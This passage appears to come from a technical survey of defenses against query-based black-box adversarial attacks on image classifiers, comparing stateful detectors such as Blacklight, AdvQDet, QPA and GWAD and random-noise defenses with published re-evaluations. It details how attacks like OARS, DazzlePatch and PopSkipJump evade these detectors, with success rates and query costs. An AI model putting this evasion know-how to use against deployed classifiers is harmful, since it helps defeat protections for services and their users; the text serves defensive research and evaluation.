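Raising Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes it stricter, since two pictures then need to share only about 15 of their 50 hashes, instead of 25, to count as a match. Against the attack with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.05, this raised the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.8% to 68%.

The reason is probably the step size rather than the noise. That attack moved every pixel value by 0.01 per step, or about 2.5 brightness levels. By the earlier formula, this leaves about 35% of the windows unchanged, so consecutive pictures share around 17 hashes. That is too few for a match under the old setting but enough under the new one.

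OARS responds to a stricter threshold by taking larger steps, and measurements showed that its queries were further apart. Every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The stricter threshold also raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs. Feng and colleagues conclude that a stricter threshold becomes a problem for honest customers before it forces the attacker to use queries too different to be informative.

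They also tried changing Blacklight's fingerprint. With four other combinations of window length and bin width, each adjusted to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the fingerprint with an established perceptual hash, NES succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

Running Blacklight and PIHA together helped somewhat more. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of NES fell from 99% against Blacklight alone to 81%, and HopSkipJump's fell from 82% to 67%. Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. An attacker doesn't need to know which detector refused a query, because the search finds a distance that avoids detection by both. Running both detectors also exposes honest customers to the false alarms of each.

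### Random answers instead of refusals

Since refusals give the attacker information, an operator might instead answer suspicious queries with random labels or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues expect that an attacker could still recognise these answers from their distribution. For example, if an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture of a cat and gets back "truck", then "frog", then "ship", they can infer that the detector has matched the queries.

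Random labels also create errors without any effort from the attacker. Someone who sends the same cat picture twice may get a wrong label the second time, which amounts to an adversarial example with no change to the picture. With ten classes and labels drawn evenly, this would happen nine times out of ten. Honest customers would also get wrong labels, without warning. At the 0.37% false positive rate that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet, about 3,700 of every million ordinary pictures would get a random label.

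*AdvQDet* suggests returning the stored answer to the earlier, similar query. This avoids random errors, but two slightly different pictures almost never get exactly the same scores, so an attacker who saw a repeated set of scores could tell that the detector had found a match. The attacker could then run the OARS search by counting repeated scores instead of refusals. Returning only labels would make matches much harder to spot.

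### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Hooda and colleagues try to explain mathematically why an operator can't simply choose a stricter threshold. They begin with a simplified detector, which is easiest to follow when each "picture" is a single number. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query gave the same result. Honest pictures cluster around different whole numbers, so they rarely match. The attacker sends a picture and then a copy with random noise δ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The detection rate is then at most

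1 − P(|δ| > 0.5) × (1 − false positive rate)

because noise larger than 0.5 changes the rounded value even of a picture exactly on a whole number, the hardest place to escape from. This gives the following limits:

| Noise β | Highest detection rate, 0.1% false positives | Highest detection rate, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 71% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |

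The size of the noise matters far more here than the false positive rate. The published formula raises P(|δ| > 0.5) to the power of the number of pixel values, which makes its limit on the detection rate nearly useless for pictures with many values. With ten values and β = 1, it allows a detection rate of 99%, but the real rate would be below 0.01% because the noise would have to leave all ten rounded values unchanged.

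Their general theorem, which gives the limit described in the section on the 2019 detector, replaces rounding with any encoder that multiplies distances by a factor between K_L and K_U. The detector flags two pictures if their codes are within τ of each other. It can therefore catch a noisy copy only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L, and it always flags two honest users' pictures if they are less than τ/K_U apart. If the average distance between honest users' pictures is M, the share of pairs further apart than τ/K_U is at most M·K_U/τ, by Markov's inequality. That share must be at least 1 − the false positive rate, so an operator who wants few false positives can't set τ above M·K_U/(1 − false positive rate). Dividing this limit by K_L gives the longest noise the detector could catch.

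The limit takes effect only at very high noise. Random noise over d pixel values has a length of about β√d. If CIFAR-10 pictures are 15 apart on average and K_U equals K_L, the limit starts to matter at about β = 0.27, while noise of 0.01 was already enough to get most NES queries past Blacklight. The theorem also assumes that similar pictures have similar codes and different pictures have different ones, but in Blacklight, changing a single bin can produce an entirely different hash. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that neither Blacklight nor PIHA meets the continuity condition, so the evidence for a trade-off in these detectors comes from their measurements.

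In the same measurements, following a gradient estimated with larger noise increased the classifier's error less at any given false positive rate. (A theorem meant to prove this is wrong as printed. For one probe at β = 0.01, it implies that the estimate almost certainly has nearly the same length as the true gradient, when it would typically be about a hundredth as long.) A stricter detector can therefore slow an attack even if it doesn't stop it. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NES slowed by less than a factor of two.

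OARS needs a distance at which the detector lets queries through and the answers are still useful. A detector that recognises much more heavily altered copies might leave no such distance. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) reports that the OARS version of Square Attack got only the first three of its 700 queries past AdvQDet. It used all three trying to determine how many squares to change, and never succeeded.

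## Detectors built after OARS and the 2026 re-evaluation

Since OARS beat Blacklight and PIHA, researchers have designed detectors that either recognise much more heavily altered pictures or look for patterns across many queries. In their designers' tests, several cut OARS's success rate to a few percent or zero. Ali and colleagues re-tested three of them in 2026 and evaded all three, though one took many attempts.

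### An encoder trained on attacked pictures

*AdvQDet* uses CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned photographs, to turn each image into a vector of 512 numbers. The detector flags a query if the cosine of the angle between its vector and any stored vector, from any customer, exceeds 0.90 (0.95 for small images). A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

The designers tune CLIP by adding 20 learned inputs, called prompt tokens, that the encoder reads along with each picture. For every training picture, they make two randomly altered versions and then run a short white-box attack on each. Training minimises this loss, both for the altered pair and for the attacked pair:

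−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine between the two versions, the sum covers that pair and the other pictures in the batch, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one other picture, with a cosine of 0.5. If s₊ is 0.9, the loss is 0.02. If an attack pushes s₊ down to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the encoder to resist that attack.

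AdvQDet detected 97% of runs within three queries across seven attacks and five image datasets, and no attack succeeded. It also flagged, within five queries, attackers who computed gradients through CLIP or even through the tuned encoder. A single flag counted as detection, as in Blacklight's tests, so flagging these attackers doesn't establish that their attacks would fail.

*AdvQDet* gives no false positive rate. Ali and colleagues measured how often a picture of one class matched a picture of another:

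| Picture | False matches at 0.90 | False matches at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 sign | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Speed limit 30 sign | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Stop sign | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Great white shark | 58% | not given |
| Lemon | 6% | not given |
| Basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer | 97.5% | not given |

These errors are worse than refusals, because AdvQDet returns the stored answer for the matching picture. A customer who sends a photograph of a skin cancer could get back the label of someone else's harmless mole. Ali and colleagues suggest that tuning the encoder on traffic signs or skin images might help, but an operator would have to do that for each kind of picture.

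### Links among many queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) uses PIHA's fingerprints but adds up similarities across queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the match is very weak, and weights the link by the fraction of hashes the two share. Linked queries form a group, and the group's score is the sum of its link weights.

Suppose an attacker uses OARS to keep each query at a 30% match with its nearest neighbour, well below the 80% that triggers PIHA. After 16 queries, the group has 15 links and a score of 4.5. QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest score is an outlier:

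G = (highest score − average score) / standard deviation

If 19 honest groups have scores that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, adding the attacker's group gives a G of about 3.6. With 20 groups, G would exceed 2.9 by chance only 1% of the time, so the attacker's group looks suspicious. Averaging the weights would have hidden the attack, because OARS keeps each weight low.

A small neural network then makes the final decision based on how the images in the group are linked. Attacks tend to produce a cluster of probes around one image, then move to another image and produce a cluster there, while benign images link haphazardly. Without this network, QPA's false positive rate against HopSkipJump rose from 0% to 5.3%.

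The complete system wrongly flagged 0.04% of benign queries on average. On frames from face videos, it wrongly flagged 0.23%, compared with 31.7% for Blacklight. OARS succeeded against it 4.1% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight. The highest success rate was 20%, for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, because that attack sometimes finished within ten queries.

QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries, so it is seriously vulnerable to attacks that need few queries. Its designers tested every attack except NES in its ℓ2 form. When Ali and colleagues switched Square Attack from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ with ε = 0.05, its success rate on ImageNet rose from 1% to 32.5%, even though QPA rejected 98% of the queries. At that rejection rate, an attacker who sends 700 queries still gets about 13 answers, roughly what a typical untargeted Square Attack needs.

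The same weakness undermines the designers' estimate that an attacker who waits for QPA's daily reset would need 333 days. They divide 6,721 queries, the average over all their attacks and datasets, by the roughly 20 queries that QPA answers before its first detection. Nearly a third of that average comes from one slow case, NES on handwritten digits. At roughly 20 queries a day, SurFree on CIFAR-10 would take about eight days, and an attack that needs 39 queries would take two days.

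### The angle between successive changes

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) presents GWAD, a detector that measures how the direction of change varies from one query to the next, rather than how similar the images are. Given three consecutive queries, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two changes, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂.

HopSkipJump sends probes x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, so the changes from one probe to the next are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In thousands of dimensions, the random vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ are almost at right angles and have almost the same length, r. The dot product of the two changes is therefore about −r², which comes from the shared u₂. Each change has length r√2, so the cosine is −r²/(2r²) = −0.5. NES sends probes in opposite pairs, x + u and x − u, and the same calculation gives −0.71.

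Since r cancels, larger noise doesn't change the angle. OARS relies mainly on larger noise. Its versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and its version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time.

Unrelated photographs also average about −0.5, but their values vary widely (*Mind the Gap* reports a standard deviation of 0.39 on CIFAR-10), while an attack's values cluster around a few points. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 values in a histogram and gives it to a small neural network trained on six attacks. GWAD raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly flagged 0.03% of ImageNet pictures, 1.3% of infrared aerial pictures and 18% of nearly identical film frames.

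An attacker can distort the histogram by mixing ordinary pictures in with the attack queries. GWAD still detected every attack when there were 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, but almost none when there were ten. On a busy service, other customers' queries would have the same effect without the attacker adding any. The operator could keep a histogram for each account, but an attacker could then switch accounts before filling a histogram.

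Park and colleagues respond with a filter that reduces each query to a 32-by-32 outline drawing and passes it to GWAD only if it resembles one of the last 100. This version, GWAD+, detected over 99% of attacks when ten ordinary pictures were sent for each attack query. GWAD+ again depends on similarity between pictures, which OARS was designed to reduce, although an outline may survive more noise than a Blacklight fingerprint.

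GWAD was trained on six attacks, all run under an ℓ2 limit, and Square Attack was not one of them. Ali and colleagues ran Square Attack in its ordinary ℓ∞ form on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 0.05 it succeeded on 99.8% of them, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. At ε = 0.01 it succeeded on 63.8%, and nearly all of these successes were within the ℓ2 limit that Park and colleagues used. Short attacks probably fill too little of the histogram to stand out, but this is only part of the explanation, because with a histogram of only 16 values GWAD flagged 36% of queries at ε = 0.05 and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

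### Scores that drift over time

Lee and colleagues begin their June 2026 paper with an attack on Blacklight's fingerprint. They argue that a detector would ideally find the most similar pair of small regions in two pictures, but an exact search is slow. Blacklight approximates this search by comparing a sample of hashes, and an attacker can keep this method from matching two similar pictures.

The attacker divides the picture into blocks as long as Blacklight's window, picks one random pixel value in each, and raises or lowers it by 50 levels, the width of a bin. Moving a value by a full bin width changes its bin whatever the secret salt is. By a rough calculation, two queries altered this way share only about one window in 30, too few for a match. Blacklight's designers had found that changes this large made the model's answers useless to the attacker, but Lee and colleagues combined them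 with the Boundary Attack and produced an adversarial example that evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. They show one picture and give no success rate.

Their replacement uses bins 80 levels wide and adds some random rounding:

bin = ⌊ ((x + salt) mod N) / 80 ⌋ + B

N is the top of the brightness scale, and B is 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0. The probability grows with the remainder when x is divided by 80. For x = 150 and windows of 20 values, it is (70/80)/20, or about 4%. The detector also picks its windows at random for each query, so an attacker who sends the same picture twice can get different results. This makes the OARS search less reliable.

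Wider bins also match more honest pictures, so a second phase checks the scores. Once at least 15 queries match, the detector takes the class predicted for the first one and follows that class's score through the sequence. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift. The Ljung–Box test measures this:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores and ρₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. If 15 scores fall in equal steps, ρ₁ is 0.8, and that term alone gives Q = 11.7. The detector's cut-off is 5.0, which Q would exceed only 2.5% of the time if the scores were unrelated. An operator can run this test even if customers see only labels.

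On each of two datasets, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 benign ones, which included 100 sequences of successive camera stills. Blacklight flagged nearly all the camera sequences. Real footage could be harder, because fading daylight would also make scores drift.

Another test mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary pictures and shuffled camera stills. The detector found nearly all the attack queries. Its false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet (9% for the Boundary Attack). At 6%, a service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms.

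In this test, however, Lee and colleagues define the rate as the share of flagged queries that were honest. If all 20 attacks ran in one stream, it contained 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 honest ones, and the 6% corresponds to about 64 flagged honest queries, or 0.9% of honest traffic. At that rate, a million honest queries would trigger about 9,000 false alarms. If attackers sent only 1,000 queries alongside that million, about 90% of the flags would be false.

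Lee and colleagues also claim that OARS now succeeds only with so much noise that the result is no longer a useful adversarial example. They tested this on 20 images from each dataset, using only the detector's first phase. OARS set the noise about twice as large as it did against Blacklight, and neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary Attack succeeded within 50,000 queries.

But the attacks in this test were weak. On CIFAR-10 they never beat Blacklight either, though Feng and colleagues' versions of them usually had. Even without a defense, HopSkipJump took over 20,000 queries, far more than in Blacklight's own CIFAR-10 tests. Lee and colleagues also didn't test an attack on the second phase, such as one that hides the drift by adding harmless noisy copies of the picture.

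### DazzlePatch

Ali and colleagues (CVPR Findings 2026) recommend that designers of any new detector measure false positives, test attacks under ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2, try several perturbation budgets, repeat each attack from new random starts, and build an attack specifically against the detector. Repeated starts matter because an attacker can try again whenever the operator clears the store.

Their own attack, DazzlePatch, works on AdvQDet and QPA by changing what surrounds the centre of the picture. The attacker cuts out the central 160 by 160 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide and pastes them into a photograph of a snowmobile or snowplough, using a new photograph for every query in a run. Square Attack alters the centre, guided only by the queries that the detector missed. At the end, the attacker puts the original border back, so the finished picture differs from the original only in the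 centre and stays within ε.

Putting the original border back could restore the correct label, so the attack keeps going after the first wrong label to raise the classifier's confidence in it. Against AdvQDet, this increased the success rate of a single run from 13.5% to 21%. The attack also averages scores over three different borders before evaluating a change. Borders of random noise didn't work because they had little effect on AdvQDet's encoder, and the detector flagged 99.6% of the queries.

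The table gives results on 200 ImageNet pictures. Each run had 700 queries, and the success rates in the repeated runs are cumulative.

| Detector and attack | One run, ε = 0.05 | Repeated runs, ε = 0.05 | More runs, ε raised to 0.09 | Queries flagged, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet, Square Attack | 14% | 24.5% (10 runs) | 49% (22 runs) | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet, DazzlePatch | 21% | 39% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) | 40.6% |
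| QPA, Square Attack | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96% (15 runs) | 17.2% |
| QPA, DazzlePatch | 34.5% | 54.5% (5 runs) | 87.5% (15 runs) | 2.6% |

Here, Square Attack changed 150 or more squares at once. Against AdvQDet it got only about two answers per run, so its successes came from random patterns that happened to fool the classifier. A detector can't prevent such successes. DazzlePatch got more than 400 answers per run, enough to guide a search.

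The 75.5% figure was obtained with a larger perturbation budget than the 0.05 used in the AdvQDet paper. At 0.05, DazzlePatch reached 39% after ten runs, which would take ten days if the operator cleared the store daily. AdvQDet is therefore still a considerable obstacle for an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified. QPA is a much weaker obstacle, since ordinary Square Attack with many squares succeeds on most pictures in a single run.

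Random cropping partly repairs AdvQDet by removing some of the border, which makes successive queries look more alike. DazzlePatch's success rate fell from 21% to 11% in a single run at ε = 0.05, and from 75.5% to 49% after all 22 runs. The attacker can respond by using a smaller patch of 130 pixels, making 5,000 queries and averaging over 20 borders, which raised the single-run rate from 11% to 17%. Cropping might also make benign images match more often, but the experiments didn't measure that.

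### Training attacker and defender against each other

Ali and colleagues designed DazzlePatch by hand. *The Adaptive Arms Race* instead trains an attacking program with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions and learns which ones earn a higher reward. The program controls the settings of a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, including the size of its probes and steps, as well as disguises such as rotating or shifting the picture. It adjusts these after each answer to bring the adversarial picture as close as possible to the original within a given number of queries.

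The defending program has the opposite goal and controls a stateful defense that can give misleading answers to suspicious queries instead of rejecting them. The researchers train each program separately and then let them adapt to each other, because a defense tuned against a fixed attack may fail once the attack changes.

The trained attack outperformed OARS and bypassed Blacklight without using its rejections, so hiding them wouldn't be enough to protect Blacklight. The new defense fully withstood OARS, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against stronger attacks. *The Adaptive Arms Race* itself concludes that attackers who adapt in this way will inevitably get past a defense that doesn't adapt too.

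### Which claims others have tested

Ali and colleagues also re-ran the OARS version of Square Attack on 200 ImageNet pictures. The table compares the designers' main claims with the results of the re-evaluation.

| Designers' claim | Result of the re-evaluation |
|---|---|
| AdvQDet stops OARS | Confirmed for Square Attack, with no successes in five runs |
| QPA stops OARS on ImageNet | 4% success in one run and 7% after five |
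| GWAD stops almost all OARS attacks | OARS not re-run, but ordinary Square Attack succeeds |
| QPA and GWAD have low false positive rates | Not tested |
| GWAD+ detects attacks mixed with ordinary pictures | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues' detector resists OARS | Not tested |
| The defense in *The Adaptive Arms Race* withstands OARS | Not tested |

The claims that AdvQDet and QPA resist OARS held up fairly well, but resisting OARS turned out to be a poor predictor of resisting other attacks. Ali and colleagues tested DazzlePatch only against classifiers that return scores. They expect that a label-only attack could replace Square Attack, but it would have to search with less information while the border changed on every query.

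## Adding random noise to inputs or outputs

An operator can also disrupt a query attack without storing any queries, by adding fresh random noise each time it answers. The noise must be large enough to hide the small score differences that guide an attack, but small enough that customers still get the right labels.

Suppose two nearby images have true margins of 0.30 and 0.29. An attacker who sees these numbers knows that the second image is closer to being misclassified. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin, the attacker might see 0.22 and 0.37 and keep the wrong image. This much noise reverses the comparison 47% of the time.

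The operator can add noise to the scores or to the picture. Noise on the scores can leave the top label unchanged, as in *Random Logit Scaling*, which multiplies all the raw scores by one random factor. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) considers a service that returns the true score for the top class and random scores for the others, though an attacker could ignore the random scores and try to lower the true one. Noise on the picture also affects the label, so it can hinder label-only attacks too, but it sometimes gives an honest customer the wrong label.

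### Small Noise Defense

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), Byun, Go and Kim propose Small Noise Defense, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value and takes one line of code. They mainly set the noise's standard deviation, ν, to 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

They ran six untargeted attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries per picture:

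| Noise ν | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Average success of six attacks | HopSkipJump's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 76.1% | 87.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 75.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 73.9% | not given | not given |

At ν = 0.01, HopSkipJump had a success rate of 6.4% after 5,000 queries, and further queries barely helped. The noise affects attackers much more than customers because label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to change the label. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed the label of 2.1% of ordinary images but about a quarter of the images that four label-only attacks sent.

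However, Byun and colleagues mostly ran the attacks with default settings, which the attacks' designers had chosen for classifiers without noise. Byun and colleagues also didn't test NES or Square Attack.

### Random Noise Defense

The Random Noise Defense of Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) adds the same kind of noise. Their main result is that its protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's probe size σ.

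To see why, suppose an attacker compares an image x with a probe x + σu. The operator adds noise νv₁ to one and νv₂ to the other. If the margin is nearly linear with gradient g, the difference that the attacker sees is about

σ(g·u) + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the difference the attacker wants to measure, and the second is noise. Their standard deviations are σ‖g‖ and √2 ν‖g‖, so the steepness of the margin cancels and only the ratio ν/σ matters. For random Gaussian directions, the comparison has the wrong sign with probability arctan(√2 ν/σ)/π:

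| ν/σ | Share of comparisons with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 49% |

When ν = 0.01, NES with its usual σ of 0.001 therefore gets the sign of a comparison right little more often than chance. If the attacker raises σ to 0.01, 70% of comparisons have the right sign, which is enough for an attack that combines many of them. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed in a CIFAR-10 test with ν and σ both at 0.01.

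They also prove an upper bound on the number of queries a gradient-estimating attack needs, which grows with (ν/σ + 0.71)². Increasing ν/σ from 0 (no noise) to 20 multiplies this bound by about 860. But Fu, Guo and Luo point out in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) that a defender needs a lower bound. The theorem allows the attack to become much slower without proving that it does.

A defender who wants a high ratio needs more noise, which lowers accuracy. Qin and colleagues reduce this drop by fine-tuning the trained network for another 50 passes over images with Gaussian noise added. The network learns to tolerate the noise, so the defender can raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05.

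They tested these defenses with 10,000 queries per picture at ε = 0.05, and chose the probe size and number of repeated queries that worked best for each attack. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NES | Square Attack | ImageNet accuracy | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 98% | 74.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 88% | 73.0% | 76% | 90% |
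| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 48% | 62% | 71.2% | 58% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 50% | 61.6% | 28% | 84% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 27% | 58.2% | 14% | 61% |

These results are much less encouraging than those of Byun and colleagues, even though the noise is at least twice as large. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice and tuning of the attacks. Both papers tested Bandit, an attack that reuses earlier gradient estimates. On ImageNet, it succeeded 16% of the time in Byun and colleagues' test at ν = 0.01 and 46% in Qin and colleagues' test at ν = 0.02, though the second test used ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2.

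Noise alone did little against Square Attack, and fine-tuning barely helped on ImageNet. Noise helped more when combined with adversarial training, where it cut Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 84% to 61%.

### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can send the same image many times and average the answers. If the noise has standard deviation s, the average of n answers has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To separate two scores that differ by d at two standard errors, the attacker needs

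d = 2s√(2/n), so n = 8s²/d²

With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is 800 queries at each point. A single comparison would take 1,600 queries and cost $2.40 at $1.50 per thousand. Square Attack averaged 73 queries against an undefended ResNet-50, so sending each one 800 times would take about 58,000 queries and cost $88.

In practice, an attacker can accept less certainty because a search can recover from some wrong steps. Qin and colleagues found that, with ν = 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, sending each image ten times raised Square Attack's success rate from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet.

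Averaging repeated queries didn't help NES on ImageNet, where its success rate fell from 24% to 22%. NES already reduces the noise by averaging over many directions. A query in a new direction reduces the noise as much as repeating an old one, and it also provides new information about the gradient.

Byun and colleagues tested their own defense against averaging by having HopSkipJump query each image repeatedly and take the majority label. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, five votes per image lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because the attack had fewer queries left for searching. They conclude that averaging has limited value, although with 200,000 queries, 20 votes per image raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%. That many queries would cost $300 per attacked image, whereas 5,000 queries were enough for 89% success without the defense.

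They also argue that averaging noisy outputs misleads the attacker because networks aren't linear. In their example, a function that sums the squares of the pixel values gives 0 for a black ImageNet picture without noise, but averages about 15 with ν = 0.01. However, this shift is the same for every picture, so it cancels when the attacker compares two. It may not cancel exactly in a real network, but the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier, and the average describes how that classifier behaves.

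Averaging fails if the noise is fixed for each input. The operator could compute the noise from the picture and a secret key, so that sending a picture 800 times would return the same answer every time. But the attacker could then change one pixel by one brightness level in each copy, which would produce new noise and hardly affect the true margin. To prevent this, the operator would have to give all very similar pictures the same noise, for instance by rounding the pixels before computing it. Using the same noise for every picture would not work, because it would cancel in every comparison.

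A stateful detector would also flag 800 nearly identical queries, so an operator can make simple averaging much harder by combining noise with a detector.

### Larger probing steps

With larger probes, the attacker needs far fewer repeated queries. If the probe is ten times larger and the margin is still nearly linear, the difference in scores grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and the number of queries at each point falls from 800 to 8. Larger probes also make queries look less alike, which is how OARS gets past detectors.

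The curvature of the margin limits how large an attacker's probes can usefully be. In one of Qin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising the probe size σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%. Enlarging Square Attack's squares beyond a certain size doubled its average number of queries. A defender can therefore set the noise size ν above the largest probe size that still gives a useful estimate, and fine-tuning makes noise that large more practical.

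### PopSkipJump

HopSkipJump is especially vulnerable to noise because it uses binary search. In the earlier example, the boundary is at 0.30, so without noise the model would misclassify the first query, at 0.5. If noise makes the model classify it correctly, the search continues between 0.5 and 1 and ends near 0.5, far from the boundary. If 5% of answers are false, a 26-query search has about a 26% chance of getting no false answers, although a false answer near the end does little harm.

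Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) redesigned the attack for noisy labels and called it *PopSkipJump*. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The centre of the curve is the boundary, and the curve's steepness and highest and lowest values depend on the noise. To find the boundary, the attack starts with many possible curves, queries the point where the answer should be most informative, and updates the probability of each curve. This search stops when ten more queries would save no more than about ten queries in the next stage.

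That next stage estimates a direction, as in HopSkipJump, but uses enough probes to match HopSkipJump's noise-free accuracy. If each answer is reversed with probability q, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the attack needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many probes. That is 1.2 times as many at q = 5%, 4 times at 25% and 100 times at 45%.

PopSkipJump also uses probes about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's for a CIFAR-10 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that probes this long hardly changed HopSkipJump's results on classifiers without noise. The voting test by Byun and colleagues kept the default probes, so it probably underestimates what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

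The next table gives results on 500 MNIST images when the classifier replaces some of its labels with random other ones. Distances are medians, relative to HopSkipJump without noise:

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump: distance (queries) | HopSkipJump, three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 (12,844) | 1.0 (38,532) | 1.0 (14,270) |
| 5% | 3.5 (13,333) | 1.2 (42,009) | 1.0 (17,856) |
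| 10% | 6.0 (13,108) | 2.2 (40,813) | 1.1 (17,931) |

PopSkipJump needed only about 25% more queries with noise than without. This kind of noise is fairly easy for an attacker to handle, because when it replaces a wrong label at random, the new label is correct only one time in nine.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested Gaussian input noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Against these defenses, PopSkipJump found adversarial examples about as close to the original as HopSkipJump did without any defense. The researchers conclude that the defenses add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. This is true when robustness is measured by distance, but the defenses can still make attacks expensive. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries, which would cost $1,500 per picture at $1.50 per thousand queries.

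### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the outputs of the network's hidden layers instead of the picture. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented in 2024, they show that the chance of misleading a score-based attacker then depends on ν/σ multiplied by

‖gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden layer‖ / ‖gradient with respect to the picture‖

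A defender can therefore look for a layer where noise disturbs the attacker most for a given loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that this ratio rises as an image gets closer to being misclassified, so the protection should strengthen during an attack.

They compared the two kinds of noise at settings that cost about the same accuracy, roughly 2 percentage points. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images four networks still classified correctly after 10,000 queries of Square Attack:

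| Network | No noise | Noise on the picture | Noise in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% |

Hidden noise worked much better than input noise on VGG19, but the difference on the other networks was small. Averaging removed much of the benefit even there. When Square Attack sent each image ten times, still within 10,000 queries, VGG19's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 23.1% with hidden noise and from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise.

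Nguyen and colleagues tested larger probes separately from averaging, and the results are harder to interpret. Larger squares helped Square Attack somewhat. SignHunter, which searches for the sign of each pixel's gradient, did far better with larger probes, but its probe size equals the perturbation budget, so it also had a larger budget. NES was weak in these tests even without a defense, leaving VGG19 with 69% accuracy after 1,000 queries.

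Against SignFlip, a label-only attack, VGG19's accuracy was 76.5% with noise added to its hidden features and 86.0% with noise added to the input image. Nguyen and colleagues did not test PopSkipJump.

### Errors without a perturbation

Adding noise to a picture, like answering suspicious queries at random, sometimes causes an error even when the attacker hasn't perturbed the picture. In Fu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, noise of ν = 0.02 made one network mislabel 4.2% of the ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly without noise. An attacker who needs only one mistake, such as a spammer trying to get a message past a filter, may only have to send the same input repeatedly.

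In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) analyse how randomness helps an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p each time, it gets all of N independent attempts right with probability pᴺ. At p = 99%, there is a 63% chance that the classifier makes at least one error in 100 attempts. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

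The attacker can also repeatedly submit an altered picture that fools the classifier only some of the time. If it works one time in ten, the attacker needs only ten attempts on average, even though the picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

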